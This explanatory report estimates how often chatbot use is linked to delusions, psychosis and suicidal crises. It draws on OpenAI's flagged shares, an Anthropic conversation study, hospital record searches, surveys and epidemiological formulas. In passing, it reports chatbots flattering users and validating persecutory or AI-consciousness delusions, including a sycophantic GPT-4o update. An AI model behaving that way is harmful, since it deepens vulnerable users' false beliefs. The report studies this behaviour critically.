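true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the system flags 0.15% of users and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. The true share of users in crisis is then (0.0015 − 0.0005) / 0.7995, or about 0.125%. Small changes in specificity change this estimate a lot.

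| Specificity | True share of users | People among a billion users | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.188% | 1.9 million | 100% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1.25 million | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 630,000 | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the detector's specificity by a tenth of a percentage point, from 99.95% to 99.85%, cuts the estimate from 1.25 million people to zero, even though a detector with any of these specificities would sound excellent. Zero isn't believable, because the surveys make it almost certain that some of a billion users are planning suicide in a given week, and some of them tell the chatbot. If the raw flagged share is 0.15%, specificity can't be below 99.85%, because false alarms alone would exceed that share.

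Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate less. If specificity is 99.95% but the system catches only half of the true cases, the true share is 0.2% instead of 0.125%.

False positives distort the psychosis estimate more because the signs are rarer. With the same 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, a flagged share of 0.07% corresponds to a true share of 0.025%, or 250,000 people among a billion users rather than 700,000.

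In its post, OpenAI doesn't report its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had already corrected the shares for error. If it had, applying the formula again would make them too low.

The company could estimate the share of flags that are false alarms by having clinicians read the conversations of a random sample of flagged users. If 667 out of 1,000 were true cases, about a third of the flags would be wrong. Missed cases would be much harder to find because, in the example with 99.95% specificity, only about 1 in 4,000 users would be a case the system had missed.

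Clinicians would also disagree about whether some users are in crisis. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging the chatbot's replies, so this doesn't measure how accurately anyone identifies users in crisis. It does suggest that borderline cases are hard to judge. If two clinicians disagreed about a quarter of 1.5 million flagged users, they would disagree about 375,000 people.

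### Figures since October 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have published new figures for the share of users in crisis since then. Its May 2026 posts about safety summaries and Trusted Contact call serious cases uncommon or rare but give no numbers. The figures on teenagers that Geo News reported in October are about time spent on ChatGPT.

The original figures also had no earlier ones to compare them with. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece, complained that this left nobody able to tell whether things had improved, and suggested quarterly reports. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had not previously been searching conversations for signs of distress, which is one likely reason for the gap.

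The 2025 shares may no longer hold. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people now use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks, and that its users have become more global and diverse. More frequent use gives each person more chances to show a sign during a week, while new users who want help only with practical tasks would lower the shares. If the 2025 shares did still hold, 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

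New figures might not settle whether the share of users who are suicidal had changed. OpenAI warned that its tools evolve, so later measurements may not be directly comparable. If the true share stayed at 0.125% while an update lowered specificity from 99.95% to 99.9%, the flagged share would rise from 0.15% to 0.2%, and it would look as if a third more users were suicidal.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

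In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential," meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on scales from none to severe. It also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized them so researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

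| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Evidence that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Evidence that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

The first row comes closest to measuring chatbot-linked delusions, but the severe grade also includes conversations in which the AI made up information. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN." In most of the groups involving distorted beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. Sycophancy that builds up over a long exchange could explain this, but so could a developing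 illness.

The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, since OpenAI counted users over a week and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week, the share of users with at least one severe conversation that week could be anywhere from 0.076%, if all ten of each affected user's conversations were severe, to 0.76%, if no user had more than one.

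For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The estimate assumes people use that chatbot for the same things as Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations they studied were about software development, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If personal conversations have a rate of 8% and all others 1%, raising the personal share from 10% to 30% increases the overall rate from 1.7% to 3.1%, even if the chatbot behaves the same way.

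The study reports more about its accuracy than OpenAI did. In a test, the first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's. But when severe cases are this rare, errors of one level can greatly distort the estimate of how common they are. If 1% of conversations deserved a moderate grade and Opus 4.5 rated one in twenty of those as severe, 0.05% of all conversations would be wrongly rated severe.

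The 95% confidence interval for users with distorted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for random variation in which conversations were sampled. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who later regret following the AI may never come back to tell it. The study would miss those people, but false alarms would raise its estimate. Wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points.

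Unlike OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues also looked at changes over time. Among conversations where users had sent feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The kinds of people who send feedback may have changed over that period, and the researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw in April 2025.

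## How many cases go unrecorded

Company logs show how many users write about a crisis, but not how many of them have become ill. Evidence about illness has to come from hospitals, clinicians, relatives and the people affected. All these sources miss cases, and some include people whose illness may have had little to do with a chatbot.

### Two searches of hospital records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Software picked out notes containing words related to AI, and the team kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their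 psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had used a chatbot. The other 17 had used one for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the total, or about 1 in 7,700. Seventeen of them (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. A company that protected only people with past psychosis would have missed 17 of these patients. Protecting everyone with a history of psychiatric medication would have missed only 3, but that group would be very large, since roughly one in six American adults takes such medication.

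The 0.013% is probably too low, because the team could find only what staff had written down. The 61% may be too high, because doctors tend to question new patients about recent changes in their lives more closely than patients they have treated for years.

Bergson and colleagues' estimate and OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages measure such different things that we can learn nothing from their closeness, although Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse, as a share of everyone who uses ChatGPT. As *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out, its figure doesn't separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI. Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose chatbot use had done harm,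 according to their notes, over 40 months and as a share of people in mental health care. If Vanderbilt had instead counted every patient with signs of psychosis in a given week, its share would have been far higher than 0.013%, because many people go to a psychiatric clinic because of those signs.

The choice of denominator matters even within the Vanderbilt data. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 would be about 0.26% of that group, twenty times the published share.

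Aarhus University's *New research* describes an earlier, similar search in Denmark. Researchers searched more than 10 million notes on 53,974 patients who had used the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, looking for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The notes of 126 patients contained at least one of these words, and for 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

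Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, since the 38 include people with eating disorders and obsessions.

The 126 patients whose notes mention chatbot use are probably a small fraction of those who had used one. Half of the patients in the study were under 28, and by 2025 a great many young Danes were using ChatGPT. If only a fifth of the patients had ever tried a chatbot, that would be about 10,800 people, and the notes would mention it for roughly 1 in 86 of them. Staff are surely more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than one that helps with homework, so they would have missed a smaller share of harmful use. But they didn't ask patients about chatbots systematically, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, believes that it found only a small fraction of the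 harmful cases. The count of harmful cases could also be too high, because the raters included any patient for whom chatbot use had *potentially* contributed to symptoms.

### Asking people about their friends

In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, surveyed his readers instead of using medical records. He asked whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting the reader, relatives, co-workers and the reader's 100 closest friends. He didn't reveal the topic in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. According to his post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, 1.7% of the 4,156 responses were yes, and these readers knew of 77 cases in all.

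To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. That makes 150 × 4,156 = 623,400 people, and 77 cases among them is about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as roughly a yearly incidence, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander's assumption of 150 contacts looks fragile, so he tested it on questions with known answers. He asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin, and how many were named Michael. The method gave 0.3% for twins (the true rate is 0.4%) and 1.2% for Michaels (1.3% in the United States). These results are impressive for such a crude method and suggest that 150 is about right. But a delusion is easier to hide than a name, especially from a co-worker. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a man named James who had become convinced that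 he needed to rescue his chatbot. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but had no idea how deeply he had been drawn in, so they would have answered no if they had taken Alexander's survey at the time.

Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough for Alexander to classify. He rejected 6 that did not sound psychotic, such as those of people who treated an AI as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60 by what the reader knew of the person's history.

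| Description of the friend or relative | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor | 19 |
| No known risk factor; odd new beliefs but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the cases in the last row, a tenth of the total, match the popular fear that a chatbot can drive a healthy person mad. Alexander therefore estimated the incidence under a strict definition at 1 in 100,000 a year. Among a billion people, the loose estimate would mean 100,000 cases a year and the strict one 10,000.

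The strict definition may be too narrow. Alexander counted drugs that can induce psychosis as a risk factor, so it might exclude the UCSF patient, who was taking a stimulant. The strict estimate also rests on only six cases, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 2 per 100,000. Bergson and colleagues found a similar proportion by other means, judging that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3 of their 28 cases (11%). But three cases is an even smaller number, and in both studies the person may have had a history that nobody knew about.

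Other errors could push Alexander's estimates in either direction. ChatGPT was more than two years old when he ran the survey, and if the 77 cases had occurred over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. But he divided by all contacts, including those who never use chatbots. If half of them used one, the risk per user would be double the risk per person. His readers are also richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, though their friends and relatives are probably more typical. Alexander offers his number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is reasonable as one.

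### People who come forward

Another approach is to invite people to report what happened to them. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, put a form on its website for people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health, and for their families and friends. It anonymized the responses and passed them to researchers at King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 accounts received between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 were about the writer and 90 were about someone else.

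The researchers found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the accounts. In about half of those, the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs, the most common of which was that the AI was conscious. Many accounts described isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. The raters often disagreed about whether a delusion was present, with an agreement score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This isn't surprising, because they were judging from short accounts written months later.

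The form shaped some of the results. It included a question for relatives and friends about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, which probably helped make that the most common belief. But it had no question for them about earlier diagnoses. People who wrote about themselves reported a psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of cases, compared with 9% of accounts by others, so the overall figure of 32% probably understates how many of these users already had a diagnosis.

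Morrin and colleagues say their accounts can't show how common such harm is. Nobody knows how many people saw the form, how many had something to report, or how many of those chose not to report it. The accounts are much more useful for learning what can go wrong.

Clinicians see people who would never fill in such a form. In January 2026 The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, most of them negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A forensic psychiatrist in California said she had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year, and that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI.

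In the Vanderbilt search, Bergson and colleagues found 24 cases dating from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which is about 12 or 13 a year for the whole medical center. One psychologist had seen seven, more than half that yearly figure. Perhaps that psychologist mainly treats psychosis and so saw an unusually large share of cases. But this difference also suggests that the written notes leave out a good deal of what clinicians know.

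Two professional organizations also ran surveys, and their results are easy to misread. The Society of Digital Psychiatry received 97 submissions from its members in January and February 2026. Of the 93 who answered whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, 31 said yes. But in its summary, the society reports that a third of professionals had encountered patients "using AI for mental health purposes," which is a much milder claim. The society's members are also likely to notice AI's influence on patients more than other psychiatrists do.

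The second survey went to a random sample of more than 22,000 American psychologists in April 2026. Only 1,242 completed it, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. This is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be much smaller. If each of these psychologists had 50 patients, and those who reported the problem had each seen it in one patient, 0.3% of patients would be affected. In the same group, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot, which could be a benefit or, for someone with a delusion, part of the harm.

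Newspapers are the most selective source of cases. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, examined 71 news articles published from September 2025 to January 2026 about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide. These are counts of articles, so a death that ten outlets covered would count ten times. Only one of the 71 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four mentioned a possible explanation other than the chatbot.

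About two-thirds of the coded articles concerned a death, compared with four suicides among the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project. Someone who knew the problem only from the news would think it was nearly always fatal, while the accounts mainly describe delusions and broken marriages. Neither proportion measures how often harm from chatbots ends in death. A member of the team behind the media study wrote in Stuff that there was no reliable estimate of how often such harms occur or whether they are increasing.

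### How a case gets lost

A case can appear in a study like Vanderbilt's only if someone notices it. If a person with a delusion lives alone or keeps his ideas to himself, nobody may realize that he is ill. Morrin and colleagues found that loss of insight, or no longer recognizing one's beliefs as a symptom, was far more common in accounts by relatives and friends. People who have lost insight can hardly report it themselves.

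The person then has to seek care. Many of the 16 people in Alexander's survey who had odd beliefs but otherwise seemed normal have probably never seen a psychiatrist about them. A family may wait for the episode to pass. Someone who dies by suicide without having seen a doctor will appear in the death statistics, but death certificates have no field for chatbot use.

Even when a patient reaches a hospital, a chatbot's role may go unrecorded unless someone asks about it. A psychiatrist whose patient has not slept for four days will ask about drugs, medication and earlier episodes, but she may never learn that he spent those nights talking to ChatGPT. Some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, a problem that *The Parallel Consultation* calls the disclosure gap. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*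 recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose.

Finally, someone has to write the answer down in words that researchers will search for. Chatbot-linked delusions are not a diagnosis, so they have no code to count. The Danish team would have missed a note that mentioned Replika or "the AI on his phone" but contained none of its 22 search terms.

These losses compound. Suppose that someone notices 80% of cases, that someone seeks care in half of those, that a clinician learns about the chatbot in a quarter of those, and that clinicians record 60% of those in notes that a search would find. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.06, so 6% of cases reach the researchers, although no single step loses more than three-quarters of the cases that reach it.

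Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. For a harm to be recorded in one, someone must detect it, recognize AI's part in it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person is most likely to be recorded. Harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces a single event that anyone would report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents covered in the media to the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections.

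### Dividing by the reporting fraction

The share of true cases that reach a given record is its *reporting fraction*. If we knew it, we could estimate the true number of cases:

true cases = recorded cases / reporting fraction.

With a reporting fraction of 6%, 28 recorded cases would mean about 470 true ones. But the 6% in the example above also accounts for people who never reached a hospital. To estimate how many of Vanderbilt's own patients were affected, we leave out the first two losses. The fraction is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%, which gives about 187 cases.

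These percentages are invented, but medicine has long dealt with a similar problem. In many countries doctors are supposed to report suspected side effects of drugs to a national agency, and they usually don't. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The studies looked intensively for side effects, then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study 94% had not, a reporting fraction of 6%. In the middle half of the studies, that fraction ranged from 2% to 18%.

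In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median reporting fraction was higher, but still only 15%. Even reactions that are hard to overlook can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its monitoring program received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. But the fraction varies widely by place, even for similar illnesses. The same review describes an Australian hospital that had reports for 72% of its patients with severe skin reactions.

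If the range from 2% to 18% applied to Vanderbilt, its 28 cases would represent about 160 to 1,400 patients, or 0.07% to 0.65% of everyone in its mental health care. But there is no strong reason to think it does. Doctors usually know which drugs a patient takes because a colleague prescribed them, but they are less likely to know about chatbot use, which would lower the fraction of cases recorded. On the other hand, reporting a side effect means filling in a separate form, while the Vanderbilt team needed only a mention in an ordinary note, which would raise the fraction.

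The formula also assumes that every recorded case is a true one. If a fifth of the 28 were mistakes, we should divide 22 rather than 28, and dividing by a small fraction magnifies the error. Even for true cases, doctors can't reliably tell from individual patients whether a chatbot caused the harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who did not know which patients were taking it blamed the treatment for five deaths. Three of those patients had received a placebo.

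### What two overlapping lists can show

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count fish and birds by catching, marking and releasing them, then catching them again.

Suppose the hospitals in a city list 60 people who developed chatbot-linked delusions last year. A support group lists 45, and 9 people are on both lists. Together the lists name 96 people. The support group found 9 of the hospitals' 60 patients, or 15%. If it also found 15% of the people the hospitals missed, its 45 people are 15% of the total, which must be about 300.

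This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use a version that Douglas Chapman published in 1951. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of people on both,

total = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Here that gives 61 × 46 / 10 − 1, or about 280 people. The lists would have missed 184 of them, and the hospitals' reporting fraction would be about 21%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the nine people on both lists. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 145 to 415. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such intervals perform poorly with small samples.

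One study used capture-recapture to estimate suicides in Cambodia, which lacked adequate official statistics. In 2012 one of the two largest Khmer-language newspapers reported 106 suicides and the other 64, with 12 in both. From these 158 deaths, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 534. In a country of nearly 15 million, that would be less than half the world's average suicide rate. It seems more likely that both papers missed the same kinds of death, such as those in remote villages, than that Cambodia's rate was really that low.

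The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Lists of people harmed by chatbots are plainly not independent. James, the man who wanted to rescue his chatbot, read a New York Times article about Allan Brooks and the discovery he had believed could save the world, and thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He contacted a support group mentioned in the article, where he and Brooks are now both moderators, so the article led to his being on another list.

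Suppose that in the invented city 12 more of the hospitals' patients join the support group because their doctors recommend it. The group now lists 57 people, and 21 are on both lists. The formula gives 61 × 58 / 22 − 1, or about 160. The number of cases hasn't changed, and the lists still name the same 96 people, but the estimate has fallen from 280 to 160 because, in the formula, a larger overlap means that the lists are more complete. Severity also lowers the estimate, even without referrals, because someone who ends up in the hospital is also more likely to interest a journalist or a lawyer.

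Being on one list can also make a case less likely to appear on another. A lawyer may tell a family that is suing not to speak to researchers, for example, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Researchers cannot tell from two lists alone whether appearing on one makes a case more or less likely to appear on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, notes that nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that each can help reveal a connection between the other two.

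For chatbots, the more immediate obstacle is that nobody can match the lists. The Human Line Project removed names before sharing its accounts, and hospitals must protect their patients' privacy. If researchers in the invented city recognized only 4 of the 9 people on both lists, their estimate would double to 560. The same unnamed person can also appear in several published stories. Becker's summary of the Times article describes a healthcare professional on medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder who believed that her dead brother was communicating with her. She is almost certainly the UCSF patient, and anyone adding up case reports and press stories could easily count her twice.

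Databases can also copy from research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It logged the Danish study as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so 38 patients became one entry. The entry's AI-written summary also includes the claim that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, which the Danish researchers had been careful not to make.

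### More awareness or more illness

Trends in recorded cases are hard to interpret because the reporting fraction can change over time. Suppose a region has 1,000 new cases in each of two years. In the first year, doctors record 2% of them. Newspapers then cover the subject, doctors begin to ask about chatbots, and in the second year they record 6%. Recorded cases triple from 20 to 60, although the true number is the same. If safer models had cut the true number to 500 in the second year, recorded cases would still have risen from 20 to 30.

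Something like this has probably happened in Denmark. Notes that mention chatbots became more common over the study period, and Østergaard thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among the staff who write them. At Vanderbilt, 4 of the 28 cases date from the first year and a half of the study and 24 from the following two years. More awareness could explain that, but so could rapid growth in the number of users or the sycophancy of GPT-4o, and the records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

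Morrin and colleagues asked when the harm began, which is better than relying on the date of the report. In most of the 86 accounts that included a date, the reported onset was between April and September 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory that April. But the form went online in August 2025, so recent harm was bound to dominate. People whose troubles began in 2023 may have moved on, and many who fell ill in early 2026 could not report it before collection ended on February 2.

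Testing Masley's claim that reports multiplied because ChatGPT's users did would require a source that recorded a constant fraction of cases as the number of users grew, and none of these sources qualifies. Attention to AI tends to grow with its use, so a larger share of incidents reaches the public record and harm appears to rise faster than it does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes this bias in the AI Incident Database, along with an opposite bias that arises because journalists lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second bias is probably much stronger, in which case a flat count of incidents could conceal a growing problem.

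A hospital could avoid much of the difficulty by asking every new psychiatric patient the same few questions about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues recommend routine questions of this kind. Recorded cases would jump in the first year because staff would find cases they had been missing, but after that a rise or fall would be much better evidence of a real change in the number of cases.

### The estimates on one scale

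Alexander's figures are in cases per person per year. The Danish figures can be converted to the same scale because the psychiatric services cover a region of about 1.4 million people. Eleven patients with delusions in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release is about 0.3 per 100,000 residents a year. This is a minimum for recorded cases, not an estimate of incidence. Some of these patients were already ill.

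Alexander's loose estimate of 10 per 100,000 is about thirty times higher than the rate from the Danish notes. The two would agree if the notes included only 3% of cases, which is within the range that Hazell and Shakir found for drug reactions. The loose estimate is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, because the notes could also have included 30% of cases, which would imply a rate of only 1 per 100,000. Alexander also counts people with odd beliefs who would never need a psychiatric service, so his figure should be higher than a count of patients even if the notes were complete.

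The Vanderbilt study can't provide a rate per resident because nobody knows how many residents its patients represent, so it can be compared with the Danish study only as a share of patients. It found 13 cases per 100,000 patients in 40 months, while the Danish study found 20 patients with delusions per 100,000 in a somewhat shorter period.

| Source | What it found | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Main limits |
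|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | 77 cases among an assumed 623,400 contacts | about 10 | Assumes that all cases arose within a year; includes people who were already psychotic |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | 6 of 60 classified cases | about 1 | Rests on six cases; leaves out anyone with a known risk factor |
| Aarhus University, delusions only | 11 patients in a region of 1.4 million | at least 0.3 recorded | Staff rarely asked about chatbots; some patients were already ill |
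| Bergson and colleagues | 28 of 215,712 patients | cannot be converted | Divides by patients, not residents |
| OpenAI, signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week | cannot be converted | Counts signs in one week, whether new or old and whatever their cause |
| Morrin and colleagues | 102 accounts with clear delusions | cannot be converted | Unknown number of people who did not report |
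| Society of Digital Psychiatry | 31 of 93 professionals | cannot be converted | Counts professionals, not patients |
| American Psychological Association | 15% of psychologists whose patients had ongoing chatbot conversations | cannot be converted | Counts psychologists, not patients; few of those invited replied |
| Hudon | 36 cases in 71 articles | cannot be converted | Journalists favor deaths and lawsuits |

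## How many of the cases chatbots cause

Alexander's strict estimate implies that about 10,000 people among a billion become fully psychotic each year after using a chatbot, despite having no known risk factor. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, because psychosis often begins in people who seemed healthy. Epidemiologists estimate how many by comparing people who had an exposure with similar people who did not, and usually express the result as an attributable fraction.

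### Two formulas

Suppose that people who don't use chatbots have a yearly risk *I* of a first psychotic episode, and that using a chatbot multiplies this by the relative risk, *RR*. Users then have a risk of *RR* × *I*. They would have had *I* of that anyway, so the excess is (*RR* − 1) × *I*. Dividing the excess by the users' total risk gives the share of their cases that are excess cases:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

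In the first section's suicide example, the relative risk was 1.1, so the fraction is 0.1 / 1.1, or one in eleven.

A second formula covers a whole population, including people who never use chatbots. It bears the name of Levin, who proposed the idea of attributable risk in 1953 for research on cancer, according to *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*. If *p* is the share of people who use chatbots, the average risk is *I* × (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)), because everyone has the risk *I* and users also have the excess. The excess, averaged over everyone, is *I* × *p*(*RR* − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

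population attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

Both formulas assume that users and non-users would have the same risk if chatbots didn't exist. If users are younger or sleep less than non-users, the number of cases attributed to chatbots will include some caused by youth or lost sleep.

The fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. A figure of about 25% for the main breast cancer risk factors therefore doesn't imply that the other 75% of the disease is unexplained, although *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes people reading it that way. If the UCSF patient would have stayed well with either normal sleep or no chatbot, her episode counts in full toward the fractions for both lost sleep and the chatbot. So a company can't reduce its own share by pointing out how much lost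 sleep contributed.

### How 13,300 extra cases could go unnoticed

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful baseline. It combined studies of first episodes of psychosis in adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), where a person-year is one person followed for one year. At that rate, a billion users would have about 266,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect.

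A relative risk of 1.05 would raise the number of cases among users to 279,300. The extra 13,300 cases would be a little under 5% of that total.

| Relative risk | Share of users' cases that are excess | Excess cases a year among a billion users | Share of all cases that are excess, if half the population uses chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 2,660 | 0.5% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 13,300 | 2.4% |
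| 1.25 | 20% | 66,500 | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 266,000 | 33% |

If none of the cases in Alexander's strict estimate of 1 per 100,000 would have happened without chatbots, the relative risk is about 1.04. A relative risk of 1.05 is therefore plausible, although nobody has measured it.

An effect of that size would be very hard to see. The confidence interval around the baseline runs from 220,000 to 317,000 cases among a billion people, a range seven times as wide as the effect of 13,300 cases. Reported rates also depend on how researchers count. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers reported about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted people arriving at a clinic for the first time. If a country improved its records, its reported rate could easily rise by much more than 5%.

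Rates of psychotic disorders also change for reasons other than chatbots. In South Korea, the recorded incidence among men without disabilities fell by an average of 2.8% a year between 2008 and 2017, while it rose by 1.0% a year among men with disabilities, according to *Disparities in the incidence and prevalence of psychotic disorders*. If half the population used chatbots, a relative risk of 1.05 would raise the national rate by 2.5%. In a country where the rate was already falling by 2.8% a year, the result would be one nearly flat year, which would be unlikely to cause alarm.

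Larger effects would be easier to find. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* reports 2,774 people with first episodes of psychosis in 17 areas of six countries between 2010 and 2015, before people used chatbots like ChatGPT. If researchers repeated the count today in a population of the same size, half of whom used chatbots, a relative risk of 1.25 would add about 350 cases, far more than chance alone would normally produce. A relative risk of 1.05 would add about 70, which chance could easily produce or conceal.

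### Four explanations for a linked case

Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of mental illness rather than a cause, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described the UCSF patient, told López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He compared it to another patient's habit of taking a lot of showers when he is becoming manic, which doesn't cause the mania. Sarma also suggested that a chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, or might bring on an illness sooner or make it more severe in people who were always going to become ill.

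A fourth possibility is that the chatbot only supplies the content of the delusion, and that without it the patient would have a delusion about something else. Patients have long built delusions out of new technology. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires connected to the bed.

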